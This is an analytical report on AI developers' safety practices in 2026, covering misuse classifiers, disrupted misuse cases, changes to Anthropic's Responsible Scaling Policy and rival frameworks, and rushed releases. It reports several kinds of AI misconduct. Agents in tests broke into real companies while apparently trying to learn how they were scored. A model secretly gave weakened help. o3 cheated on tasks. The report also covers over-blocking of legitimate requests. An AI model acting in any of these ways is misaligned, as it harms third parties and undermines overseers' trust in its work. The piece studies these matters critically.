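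Blocked requests also lose the company business. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of blocked requests (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic's September models brought the same 85% cut in biology interventions and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

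Fewer blocks could mean a more precise classifier or a laxer one, and the percentages don't show which. Anthropic checked that its new biology classifier still generally blocks harmful and borderline research, but gave no before-and-after figure for dangerous requests that got through. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports a wider cybersecurity safety margin and fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic therefore seems more likely to have improved the cybersecurity classifier than to have loosened it for impatient customers.

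Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened help with some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that users should get either full help or an open refusal. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less to learn from, but honest users can't tell whether a poor answer was restricted.

### Misuse that Anthropic caught

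Tests can't show how often people misuse a released model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives some evidence from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. But Fable had been on general sale for only about two months when the period ended, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed.

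Older Claude models contributed to serious harm. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters group used Claude in a series of thefts. They took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider. A spying operation that Anthropic linked to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic closed the accounts after much of the damage had happened, so these cases show that its monitoring detects misuse, but often late.

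Bans also can't undo work that a user has already finished. One consultant used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system uses other AI models that run on the service's own computers, and Anthropic admits that banning the consultant did not affect it.

The five biology cases are more relevant to the safeguards Anthropic is proudest of. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. In all five cases, they got around its ban on users in certain countries, and their research could have been used for medicine or weapons.

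| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | The classifier blocked the requests; the operator of the access service sent refused requests to other companies' models |
| Bird flu | The classifier confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Pox viruses | Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms | The classifier barely interfered |
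| Toxins | The classifier barely interfered |

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weak models. Anthropic judges that the models gave mostly clerical help, far less than its better models could have given. This is the best evidence from real use that the classifiers reduce harm, although it relies on Anthropic's assessment of its own product.

In the mosquito-borne virus case, Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the research. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. A refusal by one company can therefore move the work to another without stopping it.

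The other three cases fell outside what the classifier covers. Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and concluded from these cases that no classifier can reliably judge an expert's purpose. It now thinks it can safely offer frontier biological abilities only to users it has vetted, and that a general release is safe only without those abilities. This is a large concession by a company whose strategy depends on releasing powerful models with guardrails.

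### Measured benefits

The clearest measured benefits of access are in computer security. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found over 500 flaws in open-source software. Anthropic says Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through most of 2025, reports of flaws found by AI had numbered in single or double digits. Finding a flaw helps defenders only once someone repairs it, so the number of repairs would be a better measure of the benefit.

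Opus 4.6 was widely available, but Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations. The larger result therefore supports giving a powerful model to defenders, but doesn't show that selling it to everyone would do more good. The same is true of a result in science. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level guidance from people, trained an AI model that beat one recently published in the journal *Science* despite being 100 times smaller. Anthropic argues that releasing Fable 5 early brought its benefits to users sooner, but hasn't estimated how large those benefits were.

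### Rivals and downloadable models

Anthropic's guardrails cover only Anthropic's models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access so that defenders could prepare. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), AISI found within about a month that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company, succeeding in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos had succeeded in 3 of 10, and no earlier model had completed the attack. Ten runs per model are too few to tell the two apart on this test.

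FAR.AI's comparison showed that some rivals' guardrails are weaker. Downloadable models are a harder problem because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and train away its refusals.

Downloadable models are catching up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading downloadable models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI's finding was consistent with this. It rated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, about as good at cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

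In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was close to American models at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai judged it dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released them under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

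The value of a guardrail depends on what other models are available, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 groups a year seriously try to misuse a new model, and each success does 10 units of harm that the group could not have done with other tools. Without guardrails, the release adds 1,000 units of harm. With guardrails that stop 95% of the groups, it adds 50. Now suppose another developer publishes an equally capable model with no effective guardrails. All 100 groups can use that model, so the 1,000 units of harm occur anyway. Releasing the first model then adds almost no harm with or without guardrails, so its guardrails prevent almost none.

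Supporters reply that a release without safeguards by someone else would be worse than a release with them, and in the example it is 20 times worse. But the careful release reduces harm only if it replaces the careless one, delays it, or makes people better prepared for it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 even though guarded Claude and OpenAI models were already on sale. It is more plausible that a careful release helps people prepare, at least in cybersecurity. If downloadable models are four to seven months behind, defenders have about that long to use the better model to find and repair software flaws. The Mythos results show that they can do some of this when only vetted users have access. The extra time is less useful in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer than repairing software.

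### Models that attack without being asked

Misuse safeguards are designed to stop people with bad intentions, but in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board without permission, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Amodei said the incident was easy to dismiss because it did little damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

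Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins by Claude models. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

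How often models behave this way is uncertain. Anthropic at first reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter that the company hadn't fully explained which models and tests the review covered, or whether these were the only incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, says that models acted against real targets on the internet in 10 of 122 runs in a single AISI exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions. One deliberately difficult exercise can't give a rate for ordinary use, but a review of routine runs may greatly understate what the models do in harder ones.

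Anthropic's earlier tests had not predicted this. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, its automated assessment found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

A classifier that reads a model's outputs might stop some of these attacks, since it can block harmful code whether or not a user asked for it. In the AISI exercise, the OpenAI model that attacked real targets was running with its cyber classifiers off. But the known break-ins happened in tests, where developers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do. A company that builds frontier models runs this risk before releasing them, so even good guardrails on the released product can't remove it.

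Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company responded by moving high-risk cybersecurity tests to better-isolated systems and pausing its higher-risk training exercises for unreleased models for several weeks while it built new monitoring. Such precautions take time away from development, whereas the broad biology classifier saved time.

### Data that would settle the balance

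Anthropic's count of disrupted operations would be far more useful if anyone knew how many operations the company had missed. Outside testers could estimate this number by running harmless imitations of misuse from ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring staff. If the staff found 60 of 100 planted operations and 30 real ones, there would be about 50 real operations in total, assuming that real offenders are as easy to find as the testers.

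Testers would also have to measure how much a guarded model helps someone who already has the best downloadable model, since a comparison with a search engine overstates the harm a new release adds. The company's own assessment of biological risk is not enough. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although it gave third parties a near-final version to review for other dangers.

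A developer with more qualified applicants than places in its vetted programmes could measure the benefits by admitting applicants in random order, then comparing the number of flaws repaired or experiments completed by those admitted early and those still waiting. It could also publish how many requests it blocks from users in each profession, and how many attacks its agents attempt per thousand hours of work, in tests and in customer use.

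## How written safety commitments changed

Guardrails protect people from future models only if the developer maintains them and adds stronger ones as its models improve. Several companies have promised in writing to do this. Anthropic has published every version of its promises since 2023, so anyone can see which ones remained in the text as competition grew. The texts are only indirect evidence of how a company behaved, since it can break a strict policy or do more than a loose one requires.

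### The promise to pause

At the British AI summit in November 2023, Amodei explained why Anthropic had written the RSP. The computing power behind AI was growing predictably, but it was very hard to predict when a model would acquire a particular skill. Anthropic therefore decided in advance how it would respond to dangerous skills, and grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need the stricter safeguards of ASL-3, and it would pause development and deployment if they weren't ready.

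Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It had promised to wait for safeguards for the most dangerous models, but had not yet specified them.

The promise also had an exception, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer, malicious or not, passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

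The wider exception made every commitment conditional in principle, but it was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself in its opening lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
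| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New danger thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; risk reports and a public roadmap added |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April to May 2026 | Clearer statement that Anthropic may still pause; more power for its oversight trust |
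| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research |

Some of these changes had little to do with rivals. When Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six, it argued that the shorter schedule made its teams test often instead of well. That is a sensible reason, but Anthropic had also just failed to meet the rule it was changing. It admitted that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

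The change of May 2025 is harder to judge. That month Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, and it also dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users getting past the guardrails than from a few employees taking the weights. Even so, Anthropic loosened the requirement in the same month it came due. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed some delay. If the company could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

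### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December, attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the total danger depends on every developer, so if a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

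Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise without ever having paused, because it expected that keeping the promise would put it too far behind competitors. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that competition can weaken a promise before anyone has tested it.

In Gan's model of three competing labs, the chance of catastrophe fell when one lab held back, mostly because that lab stopped adding danger of its own. But the model assumes that the labs are equally careful, and Anthropic's claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on its being safer than whichever lab overtakes it.

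The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep at least ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model has moved to the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. GovAI notes that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The promises it withdrew were for expensive measures it had not built.

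GovAI also identifies a less obvious change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows how careful rivals are, because Anthropic now keeps the weaker safeguards by default instead of the strong ones.

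The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish an explanation of how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had by then committed to writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, so removing the threshold did not end this kind of analysis.

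References to cyberattacks disappeared too, and GovAI found no explanation. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, even though the company's policy had no threshold for hacking.

### What Anthropic added

In its risk reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each report and decide whether to go ahead. If the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, approval must also come from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. In that case, Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

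Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the outcome of one goal. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them, by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that had run from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October. The goal was specific enough to fail, which makes it more useful than a general promise to improve, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

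External review is meant to reduce this reliance on the company's own judgment. Anthropic must commission a review when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information readers need to assess the risk. The trust can also request a review and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their comments, which may include anything except confidential details.

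The policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, delaying if necessary |
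| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises don't address the situation that Anthropic describes as likely, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. A single careless rival with a sufficiently capable model releases Anthropic from the duty to match the careful ones. The pledge about a better safeguard would still apply, and it is the closest thing in the policy to a written race to the top. But it covers only measures that would burden Anthropic about as much as they burden the rival, and it doesn't require Anthropic to accept any delay.

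### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives his own views, not the company's. He had pushed for the change for about a year, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

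Karnofsky expects that a pause by Anthropic would mainly help its rivals. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity rather than a warning, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He also says a voluntary pause was never a core aim. METR's original proposal let a developer continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had no other way to stop them, but the developer would have had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was based on an overestimate of how clearly tests would reveal the danger.

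Karnofsky's argument about unreachable targets draws on what he saw inside Anthropic. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to need protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could try long shots that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement came later.

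Declaring that a model had crossed the line would have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but his admission gives outsiders a reason to doubt its earlier assessments, even though he is defending the company. The pressure also suggests that the promise had some force, since nobody at Anthropic would have minded triggering it if nobody had expected to keep it.

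Karnofsky's other main concern is that a company that paused when tests proved neither safety nor danger would seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic had reached this grey zone with biological risk, and he expects developers to spend a long time in it. He may well be right that a pause would fail to persuade other people, but the original promise also put the burden on Anthropic to show that its own models were safe enough, and that burden matters most when the evidence is unclear. A pause would have stopped Anthropic from adding to the danger even if no one else took notice.

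He credits the old policy with a partial success. Many teams had to cooperate to make Anthropic's biological classifiers hard to defeat, and he believes they would not have managed it without something like the RSP. But he is unsure whether the goal was worth the effort. He thinks the policy worked mostly because it set a public goal that leadership supported, and much less because it threatened a halt. If so, the roadmap should work about as well. The classifier work can't show whether he is right, because the company did it while the threat was still in place.

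Karnofsky doubts that a policy like this one would make any frontier company slow down significantly. He hopes instead that companies will adopt more and more precautions that don't slow them down, and that governments will then require those precautions. This is a more modest race to the top than the one Anthropic described in 2023, under which a company that wasn't ready would have had to wait.

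### GovAI's mixed verdict

GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, reacted rather negatively at first. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps government action, and a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect.

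They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding risk reports or roadmaps. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar promises. That fits the prediction, but those companies faced the same competition and might have weakened their promises without Anthropic's example.

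GovAI complains that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. GovAI suggests promises that would have been little burden, such as minimum spending on the roadmap or board approval before the release of very capable models.

Williams and Freund nevertheless became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They compare three options it had. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would reward it for arguing that each new model added little risk. They prefer the third option, which was to admit that it would not pause and to add other measures. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, and that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

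Other critics remain less forgiving. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin objected that the company had dropped its promise to pause and had written a separate, weaker framework to meet its legal duties, with no binding rules on how it uses its models internally. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

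Anthropic can still pause, and it made this clearer in its policy in April. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. But rivals can't rely on a decision that a company is free to make or reverse. In the formal models, restraint changes a rival's behaviour mainly when the rival can rely on it.

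### A threshold met in November 2026

The new policy's highest threshold concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for growth of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

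In July, Anthropic narrowed the definition of the threshold. If progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI only brought it back to normal, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic's aim is to detect progress that reinforces itself and keeps accelerating.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that by METR's calculation the figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. Readers of the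 public report could not have known the result was so close, which shows what outside reviewers can contribute. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This gives Karnofsky's argument some support, because a company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when crossing it no longer requires the company to stop. But METR had published its review five days earlier, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose such information, so the new policy may not fully explain the admission.

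The case also shows how much the consequences of crossing a line have changed. Karnofsky says that crossing the comparable line under the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown, although that rule might not yet have applied to a forecast about future models. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, check its models' behaviour more closely, and keep detailed records of its AI development, which AI will search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic can carry out these substantial projects while continuing to build more powerful models.

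### When a rival's conduct lowers the standard

In April 2025, OpenAI, like Anthropic, made its safeguards depend on its rivals. Under a new clause in its frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

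Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company said that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta needed no exception in its framework of the same month, because it defined its danger thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Meta's model would no longer meet that definition once a rival's model offered the same help.

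| Policy | What a rival has to do | Main limit on the company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Bring a global catastrophe close | Applies only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Must press for regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Must announce the change and stay safer than the rival |
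| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar measures | None specified |

Such clauses can make sense when dangerous help is already freely available elsewhere, because blocking it then inconveniences honest users and protects almost nobody. OpenAI's version also guards against a downward spiral, since two companies can't each be safer than the other, but this works only if each knows how safe the other is.

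As an invented example, suppose two companies each stop 95% of serious misuse attempts. Each may lower its safeguards as long as it stays 2 percentage points above its rival, and each underestimates its rival by 10 points. This mistake is plausible because outsiders can test whether a rival's model refuses a request but can't see its account monitoring and bans.

| Step | What the company believes | Company A stops | Company B stops |
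|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 95% | 95% |
| A adjusts | B stops 85% | 87% | 95% |
| B adjusts | A stops 77% | 87% | 79% |
| A adjusts | B stops 69% | 71% | 79% |
| B adjusts | A stops 61% | 71% | 63% |

After four steps, 37% of attempts get past B's safeguards instead of 5%, even though both companies have followed their rules in good faith. With accurate information, neither could have made the first move. Independent comparisons like those of FAR.AI and Gray Swan can therefore stop careful companies from lowering their standards by mistake, in addition to embarrassing companies that lag behind.

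Accurate information doesn't help if a third company really is careless. If that company stops only 60% of attempts, both careful companies may lower their own rates to 62%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI's own staff would decide what counts as a meaningful increase.

### The disputed promise not to push the frontier

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and published test scores that put its largest model, Opus, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. Some people who had followed the company closely objected that it had told them it would not do this. This supposed promise is among Anthropic's most contested, and it does not appear in any version of the RSP.

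The evidence that Anthropic committed to not advancing the frontier comes mostly from people's recollections. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said he had understood the company to be committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled getting a similar impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to move first. Both men were describing private conversations, and neither produced a written promise.

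The written record shows that Anthropic once practised this kind of restraint. In its *Core views* essay of March 2023, the company wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had held back the first Claude in 2022, and said it began deploying the model once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This makes the recollections more believable as accounts of what Anthropic intended at the time, but it doesn't show that the company promised to behave that way permanently.

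People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had broken any such promise. Anthropic had compared Opus with GPT-4's original published scores and acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 had done better on some tests. Opus was arguably level with the best public model. A promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier would have been hard to enforce even in writing, because nobody had defined how large an advance was meaningful.

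Anthropic's present position is clear. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei repeated that a good example has far more influence when it comes from the frontier, and said this was part of a strategy Anthropic had held for many years. People who remember Anthropic promising to stay behind the frontier would say the strategy is more recent. In their view, Anthropic attracted some of its early supporters by promising restraint that it later gave up, and their support helped it reach the frontier.

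## Releases hurried by competition

A company can keep to the wording of its safety policy and still give its testers very little time. Critics of the "race to the top" argument point to several releases where they think competition caused this. The questions in each case are whether a rival's release caused the hurry, which safety step the company shortened or skipped, and whether harm followed. The evidence includes companies' own admissions, press quotes from anonymous staff, and allegations in lawsuits.

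### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had worried about a rival releasing a chatbot first, and that staff had about two weeks to get ChatGPT ready. According to The Atlantic, the rumoured rival was Anthropic, which may therefore have helped to start the race even though it was holding back its first Claude model.

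Google's management declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, launched one in its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made [Google] dance".

Both launches went badly. In Google's advertisement, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges, saying that very long ones could confuse the model. The fault could have been found before the launch, since at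 least one user of an early trial in India had complained publicly about similar behaviour the previous November.

Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that an employee who tried it beforehand had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI governance group had overruled her team's assessment that Bard was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had made the decision together and had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra guardrails.

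Competition clearly drove the timing of these releases. The known harm was mostly embarrassment and some frightened users. Investors punished Google, but for a mistake anyone could check, and part of the fall in its share price may have reflected fear that Microsoft would take Google's search customers.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic dangers into a single week. One employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible for the tests agreed that the schedule was too tight and "not the best way to do it". OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but said it "didn't cut corners"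 and had held back some features to continue safety work.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in June, goes further by alleging that OpenAI moved the launch earlier after learning of Google's plans, that proper testing would have taken months, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The dates fit the first allegation. But the complaint's footnotes cite press coverage of the same staff accounts, so it adds little independent evidence about the test.

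The state also blames the hurried review for the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI. Leike himself gave broader reasons, saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

Two of Florida's other allegations concern skipped reviews. In December 2022, Altman allegedly told OpenAI's board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. He also allegedly failed to mention a product release that had not completed a required review. In 2023, he allegedly told a colleague that OpenAI's lawyers considered a safety review of another model unnecessary, which surprised the company's general counsel. The complaint doesn't link either episode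 to a particular rival.

It is harder to show that the short testing of GPT-4o caused harm. OpenAI published its safety report on the model in August 2024, almost three months after the launch, and rated the catastrophic risk "medium", which was low enough for release under its policy. The Florida Attorney General lists people who used GPT-4o before dying, killing others or losing touch with reality, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. But OpenAI spent the hurried week testing for dangers such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. More weeks of the same tests would probably not have revealed how the model would talk to a suicidal teenager over several months.

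### From months to days

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones at much lower cost. Altman called the competition "invigorating" and, as Nolan reports, said OpenAI would bring some releases forward in response. Chief executives rarely admit so openly that a rival has changed their schedule. But Altman did not say which releases he meant, and a company can save time by dropping features as well as by shortening tests. The same week, Adler announced that he had left OpenAI and warned that even a responsible developer has to speed up when others cut corners to catch up.

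On April 11, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, who described the tests as shorter and less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. A tester working on a model at the time called the change "reckless".

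The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat overstates the cut in testing time, because OpenAI spent those six months making the model safer as well as testing it. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months, which means a week of testing would have missed them.

OpenAI released o3 five days after the report. METR had early access to the model for about three weeks, longer than the shortest testing periods in the report, and caught it cheating on some tasks. But METR wrote that it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time and that more effort might have brought out stronger abilities. No one has linked a serious accident to the short testing of o3. OpenAI was competing with other developers at the time, but there is no documented evidence that competition determined the launch date.

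OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Its revised Preparedness Framework, released the following week, relied on a growing set of automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, and on slower expert studies to check that those tests measured the right things.

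OpenAI also narrowed the range of risks it tested for. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. GPT-4o had received its highest risk score for persuasion. Dropping a category also shortens testing, and better automation doesn't explain that reduction.

### The update that flattered users

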